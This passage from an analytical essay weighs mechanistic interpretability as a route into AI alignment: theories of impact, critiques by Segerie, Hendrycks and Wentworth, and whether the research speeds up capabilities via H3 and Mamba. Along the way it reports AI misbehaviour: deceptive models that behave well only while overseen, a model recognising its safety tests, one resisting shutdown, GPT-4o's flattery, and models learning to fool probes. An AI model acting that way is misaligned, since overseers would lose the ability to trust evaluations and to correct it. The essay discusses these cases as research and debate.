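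These totals don't show what newcomers most wanted to work on, or how many papers were about sparse autoencoders. MATS's figures on applications to interpretability streams cover only one summer, so they can't show a trend. Interpretability's share of MATS fellows fell before either announcement by Nanda's team.

The share of ARENA participants who chose interpretability as their favourite part of the course fell from 52% in the round that began in January 2026 to 35% in the next, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance.

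*Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 review of technical AI safety, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work in that area. *Other interpretability*, from the same review, estimates 30 to 60 for a mixed category that includes pragmatic work. The two figures can't simply be added because the lists of researchers overlap. Repeating these estimates later could show whether people moved between the two areas.

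Recent project topics suggest that interest spread to other methods in mechanistic interpretability. In Anthropic's fellowship programme alone, one project developed a new kind of sparse autoencoder, as *Circuits Updates* reported in June 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced the J++ lens in October, and Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons followed in November. Fellows' projects partly reflect what their mentors want, so they are better evidence of the direction of research than of what attracted people to it.

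Google DeepMind also kept releasing sparse autoencoders. Three weeks after announcing its pragmatic approach, it included them in Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of interpretability tools. Callum McDougall, the founder of ARENA, had helped write the announcement of that approach, and ARENA added its chapter on alignment science a few months later. The approach may have prompted the chapter and so reached beginners quickly, but the timing alone doesn't show this.

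Curiosity-led work also continued. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) considers whether circuits compete to survive training and what should count as a circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius wrote the essay during the Iliad Fellowship, inspired in part by a conversation with Ngo.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had expected many people to leave once confidence fell, but anyone who did is hard to find. Dan Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change of direction because most people "pivot quietly". Someone who quietly returns to physics is even harder to trace.

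Josh Engels was among those who stayed. He was one of the MIT researchers who found that autoencoders, the field's most popular method, gave probes no overall advantage. He then joined Nanda's team, one of the field's leading safety teams, and helped write its announcement later in 2025.

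## Arguments over whether the recruits' work reduces catastrophic risk

The case for interpretability also depends on theories of impact, which state the steps by which a piece of research would lower the risk from AI. Neel Nanda listed 20 of them, and the main ones fall into four groups. A theory can fail at any step, so one with five steps that each have an 80% chance of working has only about a one-in-three chance of working overall.

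| Theory of impact | Steps | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | A deceptive model's internal activity differs from an honest one's; researchers find the difference; their detector works in new situations; developers act on the alarm | Showing that the detector works on a model nobody trained to deceive |
| Auditing | Inspectors look for flaws of any kind before release; they find the dangerous one; the developer repairs its cause; competitors don't release a model with the same flaw | Everything after the discovery |
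| Better science of models | Researchers find general principles in today's models; the principles hold for later ones; developers use them to prevent dangerous behaviour | Making a useful prediction before the behaviour appears |
| Field-building | People come for the science; they learn about AI risk; they stay; they move to whatever work reduces it most | Moving to other work |

Most of these ideas are older than the term "mechanistic interpretability". Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports that Olah ranked auditing first, followed by designing networks with an understanding of why they work, and training models on how they reach an answer as well as on the answer itself. By then, Olah also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists into machine-learning research. They already knew how to study circuits, and he thought they would find experiments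 much easier and new results plentiful.

### Catching a deceptive model

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, published a long argument against nearly all of Nanda's theories. He had steered many students towards interpretability and come to regret it. His general objection was that there are more direct ways to pursue almost every safety goal than looking inside the model.

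His main example was deception, because he thought concern about it usually motivated the research. One hope was to list all of a model's features and check them for dangerous ones, but a feature for guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun, which a safe model should also be able to do. Danger comes from the way many harmless parts work together, much as a molecule's danger doesn't follow from its atoms.

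Researchers may also find nothing when they inspect a deceptive model, because it may not have formed a plan to seize power yet. Segerie quoted Hubinger's comparison to a factory cleaning robot, which has no need to plan for being in a jungle. A model might likewise behave well because someone is in charge, and plan to seize power only when it gets the chance.

Segerie preferred to read a model's written reasoning. He estimated a chance of about 60% that the first models capable of planning a catastrophe would have to reason in readable English. Hubinger replied that the alternatives to interpretability were even harder, and that a model need not write out its deception recognisably. Both have since turned out to be partly right. Written reasoning was enough to explain why one model resisted shutdown, but Anthropic's interpretability team now expects it to become less informative as models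 do more reasoning without writing it down.

Segerie also warned that training a model against an interpretability tool teaches the model to fool the tool, and that interpretability research could help people build more powerful systems. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that both objections apply to any method for building aligned models. Shah wrote that if Segerie believed them, he should have attacked alignment research in general. Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance (the rules and agreements that constrain AI developers), and said he had chosen interpretability as a narrower target.

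Shah's reply is a good defence of interpretability against other alignment research. It doesn't help someone who is choosing between interpretability and policy work.

In 2025 Nanda gave up hope that interpretability would reliably detect deceptive AI. He argued that no other method would do so either, and that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. Stanford professor Chris Potts takes a similar position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large teams attacking the model from the outside, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

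Adding a poor interpretability tool to behavioural tests can reduce risk, but it can also increase risk if the company then tests less carefully. Suppose the tests miss 10% of dangerous models and the tool misses 70%. If they miss models independently, together they miss only 7%. But if the company tests less carefully because it trusts the tool's all-clear, and the tests now miss 15%, together they miss 10.5%, which is worse than careful testing alone.

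Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no deception circuit, one may still exist in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that every such report state how much of the model the researchers examined.

Even a careful explanation of a tiny network can be wrong. Nanda and someone he mentored used representation theory to explain how small networks combine the elements of a mathematical group. According to Barez and colleagues, a second team later argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then showed that both were incomplete. If good mathematicians can misunderstand a toy network, a finding that a large model is safe deserves a lot of suspicion.

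### What a successful audit would change

Olah argued that auditing gives developers a second try, because they can inspect a model before release and, if it has learned something dangerous, throw it away and train another. He and his colleagues practised with a game in which one researcher altered an image classifier, for example so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. The 2025 exercise with a hidden goal was a later version of this game.

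Even accurate audits may not prevent a catastrophe. Shah has pointed out that if a model is safe, skipping the audit would have done no harm. If an audit finds that a model is deadly, a careful company will withhold it, but a less careful one may soon release something similar. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, added that retraining the model will probably reproduce the flaw unless the developer understands what caused it.

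Interpretability could help repair a model, but only up to a point. Barez and colleagues note that a researcher who understands the circuit behind a model's refusals still doesn't know what the model ought to value. Somebody has to decide that separately and then find a way to train the model to hold those values.

Defenders can reply that an audit also gives other people evidence. Nanda's list includes the hope that a clear case of hidden deception would persuade sceptics and help companies agree to slow down. Segerie thought that governance work and ordinary demonstrations would do this more directly. Hubinger expected governments to rely heavily on safety evaluations and thought that good ones would probably need interpretability. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit supports Hubinger. It showed that the model got a perfect score on behavioural tests partly because it recognised them, so a regulator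 who saw only the score would have been too confident in the model's safety.

### Explanations of enormous networks

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards. They compare large models to the weather. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron, because the behaviour of such systems depends on countless weak interactions.

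The critics' argument is partly about size. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short were accurate, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. A useful summary has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The experiment in which sparse autoencoders recovered mainly the common features is consistent with this concern.

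Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, handled one task. The parts the team identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they explained the model's behavior only partially at best. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources, and that safety plans should assume interpretability will fail.

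The argument about size is strong against a one-paragraph explanation of a model, but few researchers expect an explanation that short. In 2019 Olah imagined readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2023 that explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. That figure follows if each parameter counts as about one bit, human concepts shorten the description a thousandfold to a billion bits, and a word carries about ten bits. Nobody could read an explanation that long, but people or other AI systems could search it for answers to particular questions.

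Greenblatt was still pessimistic, because he set a demanding standard. A researcher should be able to explain a randomly chosen part of a model so well that the explanation is worth 90% of the computing power used in training. One of the field's best results, the study of curve detectors in an image model, recovered about half of the performance. By Greenblatt's measure this was probably worth less than 10%, because a network trained with a tenth of the computing power loses much less than half of its performance.

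Potts replies that people built these networks and so should find them easier to understand than living things. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it is not evidence that current methods will succeed, and Potts accepts that they may not.

Hendrycks's alternative, representation engineering, is closer to the recruits' work than his criticism suggests. Researchers using it study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them, for example to make a model more honest. Many people who entered through mechanistic interpretability now do much the same with linear probes and steering vectors. His objection therefore applies mostly to the ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks, which Nanda's team has since abandoned too.

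Hendrycks had earlier deliberately left interpretability off a list of open safety problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the reduction of dangers around a system's use. Hendrycks explained that they avoided a broad call for interpretability and chose narrower problems that seemed more tractable and more neglected. Two of these were making models honest and detecting abilities that emerge unnoticed. People who look inside networks can work on both, provided that they start from the safety problem.

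### Basic science and its unpredictable uses

Richard Ngo's reply to Segerie was an earlier version of his case for open-ended science. He argued that no one could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it. He thought interpretability was the best available way to learn how neural networks work, and that this alone was reason enough to do it.

Segerie objected that the same defence would justify almost any research. He also argued that interpretability had so far explained surprises after others had found them. Researchers first noticed grokking in a network's test scores, as a sudden jump from memorising training examples to solving new ones, and only then looked for the mechanism. Ordinary measurements during training had also shown the sudden improvement that researchers later linked to induction heads. For the scientific theory of impact to work, interpretability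 has to predict a dangerous change in time for someone to prevent it.

Another commenter thought that anyone who wants a theory of neural networks should work on one directly. Mathematicians already have several partial theories of how training shapes a network, and interpretability could test where they fail. Ngo doubted that these theories would connect well enough to the real world that networks learn from. The question matters for recruitment because a mathematician could enter alignment research through either theory or interpretability.

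David Bau, whose group edited facts in a language model, reportedly made a historical argument at a safety workshop. In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out by reasoning alone that heredity must involve digital information, but he got no further, and Crick, Franklin and Watson made the breakthrough with X-ray data. A reader objected that this leaves out Erwin Schrödinger, whose 1944 book on the nature of life helped draw other physicists, including Crick, into biology. The example therefore supports the value of data, theory and newcomers from physics about equally.

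Olah also expected developers' attitudes to change. If understanding part of a network became normal, they might become more uneasy about the rest. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer calculate the loads, they find the lack of a calculation alarming. Segerie feared instead that a few attractive results would make people think they understood models when they hardly did.

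Even Ngo, though, agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

### Tidy puzzles and missing tools

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, assessed the field from an engineer's perspective in a series of essays that Segerie drew on heavily. He found that researchers mostly worked on toy examples, chose cases that came out well, relied too much on human judgement and seldom combined their methods. In early 2023, no company was publicly known to use an interpretability method in a leading product. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a safety filter, but it only measured how similar a picture's internal representation was to a list of forbidden concepts.

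Casper also complained that people judged interpretability more leniently than other research. Segerie illustrated this with an automated jailbreak method from 2023, which broke the safeguards of leading chatbots without any account of their internal mechanisms. He suspected that the safety community would have been ecstatic if interpretability researchers had done the same by studying circuits.

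Explanations of even the best-known circuits can be narrow. The account of how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about Mary and John explains why the model prefers one name to the other, but not why it considers those two names in the first place. Segerie could not see how collecting more circuits of this kind would ever reveal deception.

Potts concedes much to critics like Casper. He advises the field to work on important problems instead of toy problems chosen to show off a method, and he wrote in August 2025 that he still could not point to a safety success. Earlier that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun giving users absurdly flattering answers. People noticed the problem by reading those answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither finding nor fixing the problem required analyzing the model's circuits.

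A few weeks later Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose audit is the kind of practical use that Casper had found missing. This one example doesn't refute his complaint about the whole field, but it is no longer true that no company uses interpretability in practice. Shah had already agreed with part of the criticism in 2023. He was losing enthusiasm for hand-made explanations of simple tasks, and thought practical tasks were a useful check on researchers, who would fail at them if they had misunderstood the model.

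John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, tries to explain why people drift towards tractable problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on how to get a model to report what it knows, even if something has tampered with the sensors people use to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier topic, produces a small result and gets another grant. When this happens across a whole field, most of the researchers who stay are like Bob, whether or not their topics matter.

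Wentworth thinks people also flinch from the hard part of a problem. They glimpse it, see nowhere to start, and return to an easier version with some excuse. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* describes the same pressure more sympathetically, saying that interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while many of the directions that could help more are "utterly soul grinding" to work on.

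Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to Wentworth that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like progress at the time. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with size, but both turned out to be very important. Gao added that most research in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment, even the most admired work was poor.

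Wentworth largely exempted interpretability from the streetlight criticism when Gao pressed him on it. He thought most interpretability work was bad, but that its culture was much closer to what he wanted, and that it might plausibly solve the core problems if the world had about ten times longer than it seems to have. People who cite the streetlight criticism against interpretability usually leave this out.

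Wentworth's remedy resembles the recruitment route. He blames the shortage of good work on student clubs that recruit ordinary science undergraduates, and wants people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc instead. He praised ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a place where such people gather. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had brought Paul Riechers into the field, was one of its organisers. Oldenziel was flattered by the praise but called blanket dismissals of other alignment research silly, and said he found sparse autoencoders exciting.

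### Is recruitment a benefit in itself?

Segerie thought outreach was the best argument for interpretability he had found. He considered interpretability an engaging introduction to AI research and used it in his own classes. He thought it attracted technical people very successfully, and compared it to a honeypot. But he thought most of those people should then work on something else, unless they were unusually good at interpretability.

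In his experience they didn't. Fourteen of the 16 final projects in ARENA's June 2023 course were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and Segerie saw applicants try hard, fail and become discouraged. Counts of successful entrants leave out this harm from the field's popularity, although Nanda has also met rejected applicants who decided to pursue a research career because of his research task.

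Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, disputed what the projects showed. He said they were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants chose interpretability partly because they had spent the course around people who worked on it. When ARENA asked participants how their views had changed, some had become more positive about interpretability and others less positive, but nearly all had become more positive about technical safety research overall. This is some of the better evidence for recruitment because it suggests that people's interest spreads beyond the subject that attracted them, although it covers only how participants felt at the end of a course.

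Interpretability training probably carries over well to other experimental safety work, which also requires careful testing. It carries over much less to governance, where the work might be drafting a licensing rule or a definition that a court can apply. Wentworth would add that it doesn't prepare people for the hardest theoretical problems either, because he has tried to train people for those and found no substitute for years of technical study.

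Narrow puzzle-solving can also become a habit. Someone who has spent two years on small circuits has a reputation, colleagues and a list of next steps in that subject, and would be a beginner in another. Nanda said he would stay in interpretability even if another subject were twice as valuable. The field-building theory requires recruits to move to other subjects as well as to have skills that transfer, and they may not move.

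Whether interpretability takes people from work that fewer people do depends on what each person would have done otherwise. Segerie argued that policy badly needed technical people and could use them quickly. He cited career advice by Ngo, who thought a complete beginner might advance knowledge of some governance question within six months. If a newcomer was ready to do that, spending two years on circuits instead was a large loss. Riechers would probably have taken a physics post in Spain, so his interpretability work did not draw him away from safety policy. Most MATS applicants to interpretability streams also applied to streams on dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the typical fellow falls between these two cases.

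Barez and colleagues point out that the money and staff the field puts into interpretability can't go into behavioural safeguards, safety training or monitoring, which may reduce risk sooner. Some newer methods for tracing features across layers already take thousands of processor-hours on a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models are out of reach. They also warn that waiting for complete understanding could delay useful products and the experience that comes from using them. They want investment spread across all these areas, and ask funders to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the money.

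They don't make such an estimate, and nobody else seems to have made one for people. Money is easier to move than people, because a funder can redirect a grant next year, while a physicist who loves circuits may produce very little when assigned to something else.

Entrants can adopt interpretability methods without adopting the aims of alignment research. Most academics surveyed by Mosbach and colleagues valued interpretability for ordinary scientific or practical reasons, and Potts advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" partly to recruit more of his colleagues. That would probably bring more people into interpretability but a smaller proportion of them into alignment. Segerie worried that some safety research serves mainly to make AI companies look responsible.

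Hendrycks doesn't think researchers' aims matter so much. He wants more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and argues that the necessary improvements can't come from "just a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions". When he and his co-authors wrote for academics in 2021, they kept existential risk mostly implicit and tried to attract people with interesting problems and prestige. Their approach is very close to the case for interpretability as a recruitment route. In effect, Hendrycks accepts this kind of recruitment but objects to using interpretability for it.

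He is right about research used for detecting deception or auditing. A reliable lie detector works just as well if its inventor built it out of curiosity. But the field-building theory depends on people changing what they do when the risk requires it, and someone who never cared about the risk has no reason to.

### Facts, and how much time is left

Some of these disputes are about facts researchers could establish. Once they have enough real cases, they can test whether a detector trained on planted deception also catches deception that arises on its own. They can measure whether models' written reasoning stays readable, and track former interpretability fellows to see how many move to other safety work. The argument over whole networks is also partly factual, since Greenblatt's standard gives a rough way to measure how much of a model an explanation covers.

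Other disagreements depend on when dangerous AI will arrive, so two people can agree about every experiment so far and still disagree about whether a young physicist should spend the next three years studying features. Wentworth's remark about having ten times longer implies that he would judge the same research quite differently if dangerous AI were further off. Segerie said he would gladly put more effort into alignment once the nearer dangers of misuse and gross negligence were under control. Ngo's examples from the history of science took decades or centuries to produce results.

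The value of recruitment is especially sensitive to when dangerous AI arrives, because recruits must train before they can contribute. Suppose an interpretability recruit needs two years to become useful and a policy recruit needs six months. If dangerous AI is three years away, the interpretability recruit contributes one useful year and the policy recruit two and a half, so interpretability work has to be 2.5 times as valuable per year for the two to contribute equally. If dangerous AI is ten years away, they contribute 8 and 9.5 years, and interpretability work needs to be only about 1.2 times as valuable per year. These training times are invented, and better AI tutors may shorten both.

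Part of the disagreement is political, and neither experiments nor forecasts of AI progress would settle it. Segerie believes that enough cooperation between governments and companies could prevent a catastrophe, but that no amount of interpretability could do so alone. Someone who thinks such cooperation is unlikely will want as many people as possible working out how to make AI systems safe, even with slow and partial methods.

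## Whether interpretability findings speed up AI capabilities

People who learn how neural networks work may also discover ways to build stronger ones, known as capability insights. If recruits produce enough of these, dangerous AI will arrive sooner, leaving less time for alignment research. The route could therefore do harm even if all its recruits stay in safety. Recruits who leave to build stronger models are a separate problem, though MATS knew of very few among its early alumni.

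### The 2023 debate about publishing

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways the research could strengthen AI. Making a network easier to interpret might also make it more capable, a finding might inspire a new design, and good tools might let developers test changes faster. They knew of no network that had become more capable because someone made it more interpretable. But the teams behind two recent designs had confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation.

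The case for publishing interpretability research openly was partly about recruitment. Newcomers can't build on documents that circulate only among friends, and they need publications to get noticed. Outsiders who see interpretability work at a conference may become interested. People who expect criticism also check their results more carefully.

However, nobody can take back a published insight, and most people in machine learning don't work on alignment. A few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a record of harmless publications is little evidence that the next one will be harmless. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing the riskiest findings only to trusted people at first and publishing the rest widely. They thought basic insights into how networks work needed the most caution, and descriptions of another circuit the least. They told beginners not to worry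 much about a first project.

Neel Nanda, one of several people who gave an opinion, wanted a large field that included academics who were excited about capabilities. He accepted that such a field would do some harm, but he cared more about its culture and would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status in it. Nate Soares, who also gave an opinion, would have preferred a large community that shared its research internally and promised not to use it to build stronger AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he wanted people to keep admitting that there was a trade-off, even if they decided in favor of openness.

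Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about recruitment. An academic at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit colleagues aggressively, because they were already publishing many papers that alignment researchers might call capabilities work and would publish something anyway. The academic expected them to choose interpretability topics that also helped capabilities, but thought this would still be an improvement. James Payor compared seeking prestige from capabilities researchers to "drinking from a poisoned well", because those researchers would most admire whatever helped them. Payor preferred to recruit through workshops with invited guests.

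Another commenter thought publishing was clearly good for relative progress because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. In the discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study*, someone argued the opposite from the same imbalance, because the more numerous capabilities researchers would find more uses for any advance.

A hypothetical example shows why both arguments sound right. Suppose a published tool makes 200 safety researchers 5% more productive and 20,000 capabilities researchers 0.1% more productive. Capabilities research gains the equivalent of 20 people and safety research gains 10. But if each group has ten years of work ahead, the safety researchers finish nearly six months early and the capabilities researchers less than four days early. The percentages matter more than the headcounts, so the case for restraint holds only if findings speed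 up capabilities research by a percentage comparable to the speedup for safety.

### From induction heads to H3

The best-known example began as an attempt to make language models cheaper. In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary x of fixed size and updates it once per token:

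xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ, yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the new token's representation, yᵢ is the output, and training determines the values of A, B, C and D. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, but these models were worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tests. In one, the model had to recall which token came after a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and had to answer "2". They chose these tests because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning.

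Existing state-space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V).

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, as in attention. The short memory holds the last few tokens, and the long memory can hold something for the rest of the text. For the key "a", the layer can work like this:

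| Token read | Was the previous token "a"? | Long memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | empty | nothing |
| 2 | yes, so store this token | 2 | nothing |
| c, 4, b, 3, d, 1 | no | 2 | nothing |
| a | no | 2 | 2, because the current token is "a" |

The short memory works roughly like the transformer head that copies the preceding token into each position, and the last multiplication works roughly like the induction head. Fu and colleagues then compared designs on the two tests and on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

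| Design | Marker test | Pairs test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an older state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

Without attention layers, H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. But when both H3 and Gated State Spaces had two attention layers, H3 was better by only 0.2 perplexity, so most of the mixed model's improvement came from ordinary attention. The tests also predicted performance on real text imperfectly, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but better on real text.

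Interpretability was only one of H3's sources. The pairs test came from a 2016 paper on neural networks' memory, and the multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. H3's speed also depended on new software for running it on graphics processors. Anthropic's work mainly gave the team reason to believe that two toy tests mattered for real language. Later experiments weakened that reason by showing that other heads matter more for learning from solved examples in a prompt, so a finding can help developers even if it is partly wrong.

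In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 and described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Their 335-million-parameter model matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation. If the same saving held for the largest models, a developer would get 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much from the same computers. If developers' computing power grew fourfold a year, a rate made up for illustration, the saving would be worth about two months of growth (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4 = 0.16 years).

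Neither design solved the problem. In *Zoology* (2023), a team from Stanford and two other universities trained 17 language models and found that the best designs of Hyena's general type still performed worse than attention. Weaker recall of information from earlier in the text accounted for 82% of the gap. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a model of the other type with 1.4 billion. The team replaced the old pairs test with a harder one that has questions about several pairs in the same text. Researchers still use the newer test, as in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026).

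### Did any of this reach leading models?

In the discussion of the H3 case, Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, no design inspired by interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. This claim was reasonable in 2023 but is no longer quite true, at least for models whose designs are public.

The clearest link between interpretability findings and AI capabilities is Mamba, a state-space model that uses each token to select what to keep in its summary and what to discard. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) based this selection mechanism partly on the induction-heads test and built the architecture by simplifying H3's. Nvidia now uses Mamba layers in very large models, including the 550-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which combines them with attention.

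Other leading models have a weaker connection to H3. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model when Kimi (2026) announced it. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces its main memory mechanism to linear attention, not to H3, although the model also uses short convolutions to mix each token with its recent neighbours. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) traces such convolutions in Mamba and one linear-attention design to H3's short memory, but also cites Primer, a separate design with a similar component. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also uses linear attention, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*. Several other leading open models, including DeepSeek V4, use different kinds of attention.

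Developers mostly gain speed. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia explains that a Mamba layer stores a fixed amount of data while generating text, whereas an attention layer stores more with every token, so the Nemotron 3 models can produce more text in the same time than similar-sized transformers. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka sees the same aim in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Cheaper text counts as a capability gain because a company can run more agents, or let each one reason for longer, for the same money.

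*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with linear layers still retrieve information less well at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, even under training conditions that favoured them. This helps explain why developers keep some full attention.

The induction-head account suggested a useful recall test, but Mamba doesn't pass it the way the account would predict. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that transformers solve the test by induction, while Mamba retrieves the answer directly. The short convolution attached a key to its value, as induction requires, in only one of the Mamba models studied.

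*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a more direct use of the mechanism. It changes attention so that one layer can do both steps of induction, which normally takes two layers. Olsson and colleagues had already run a similar experiment to test their own theory, which shows that a test of an explanation may differ little from a new design.

### Using a model's internals to train it

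More recent uses involve training instead of architecture. In "Features as Rewards", which Goodfire published in February 2026, probes that read the activations of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, supplied rewards for training. Goodfire's *Large Language Models* reports 58% fewer hallucinations (invented facts) and no loss on performance benchmarks. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much as having another language model judge the answers.

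This is a stronger example than H3 of interpretability speeding up capabilities, because interpretability is part of the method, not just a source of ideas. It also improves safety, since confident false answers can harm people. But customers will pay for a more accurate model. Training against probes may also teach a model to hide errors from the probes, as critics of interpretability warned in 2023.

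Other teams use internal features to choose or repair training data. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes faulty examples in which the preferred answer helps with a dangerous request presented as fiction. In one test, a model trained on these examples explained how to make a handgun fully automatic, while a model trained on the corrected data refused. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses probes or autoencoder features to trace a model's behaviour to training examples. A developer could use the same approach to find data that makes a model dangerous or data that makes it better at programming.

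In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to select fine-tuning data to try to improve model performance. They write that a critical gap remains between finding features and using them to improve models, which suggests that such uses were still uncommon in April 2026.

Chris Potts makes a broader claim in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, crediting studies of attention, including work on tokens that attract unexpectedly large amounts of it, with "numerous fundamental improvements" to language models. If he is right, these improvements matter more than H3. But he counts informal analysis by people trying to fix a model as interpretability, and they would probably have done that analysis even if interpretability did not recruit people into alignment.

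### Can anyone separate safety from capabilities?

The usual reply is that capabilities come mostly from other work. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most advances had come from broad insights combined with trial and error, rather than from detailed knowledge of networks. Chan added that clever architecture usually loses its advantage as models grow, though he allowed exceptions such as attention and residual connections, which carry information past a layer. Both are now in nearly every language model, so even if interpretability findings have contributed little to capabilities for a few years, a single later finding could still contribute a lot.

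Other alignment research carries the same risk, as Rohin Shah told Segerie. In Hobbhahn and Chan's collection of opinions, Stephen Casper gave the example of training on human feedback, which began partly as alignment research and helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Casper also noted that many methods for making networks more interpretable had made them perform worse. He thought that if a project is too dangerous to publish, it may be better not to do it.

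Another contributor, who signed as Lucius, thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still so poor. He argued that reliable alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably build a much stronger one. If so, the weakness that has kept interpretability from speeding up capabilities also limits its use for safety.

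Some interpretability findings may help alignment more than capabilities. In the H3 discussion, one person recommended studying models' values because the findings would mostly help alignment. Someone else observed that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a first workable method for alignment could be very valuable. Detecting a hidden goal fits this description better than developing a general theory of how networks store information, a question that also tends to attract physicists.

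Any one newcomer adds little risk, but the risk from the whole field may not be small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one paper in 2,000 contains a major capability insight. Someone who writes five papers would have about a 1 in 400 chance of producing one. A field that publishes 800 papers a year, about as many as were submitted to the main workshop in 2026, would produce one every two and a half years on average. The induction-head work came from an established team at Anthropic, so newcomers may be less likely than average to make such a finding.

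### Evidence that would show a large effect

A developer could train two large models that differ only in a component inspired by interpretability, and measure how much computation the component saves at equal performance. Rewards based on internal features should be compared with the best method that uses only the model's answers. A saving of 30% or more in a leading model would be strong evidence that interpretability findings speed up capabilities.

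Even then, the finding's contribution is only the time it saved. If another team would have built the same thing three months later, it saved three months. Dated drafts, code and interviews could help establish who was already close. Primer's short convolutions suggest that someone was already close to H3.

Researchers could also list the main components of the leading open models and trace where each came from, instead of starting with papers that mention interpretability. Companies that keep their designs secret would have to do this themselves. They could also record how often an interpretability result changed a training decision, and whether the change made the model safer, more capable or both.
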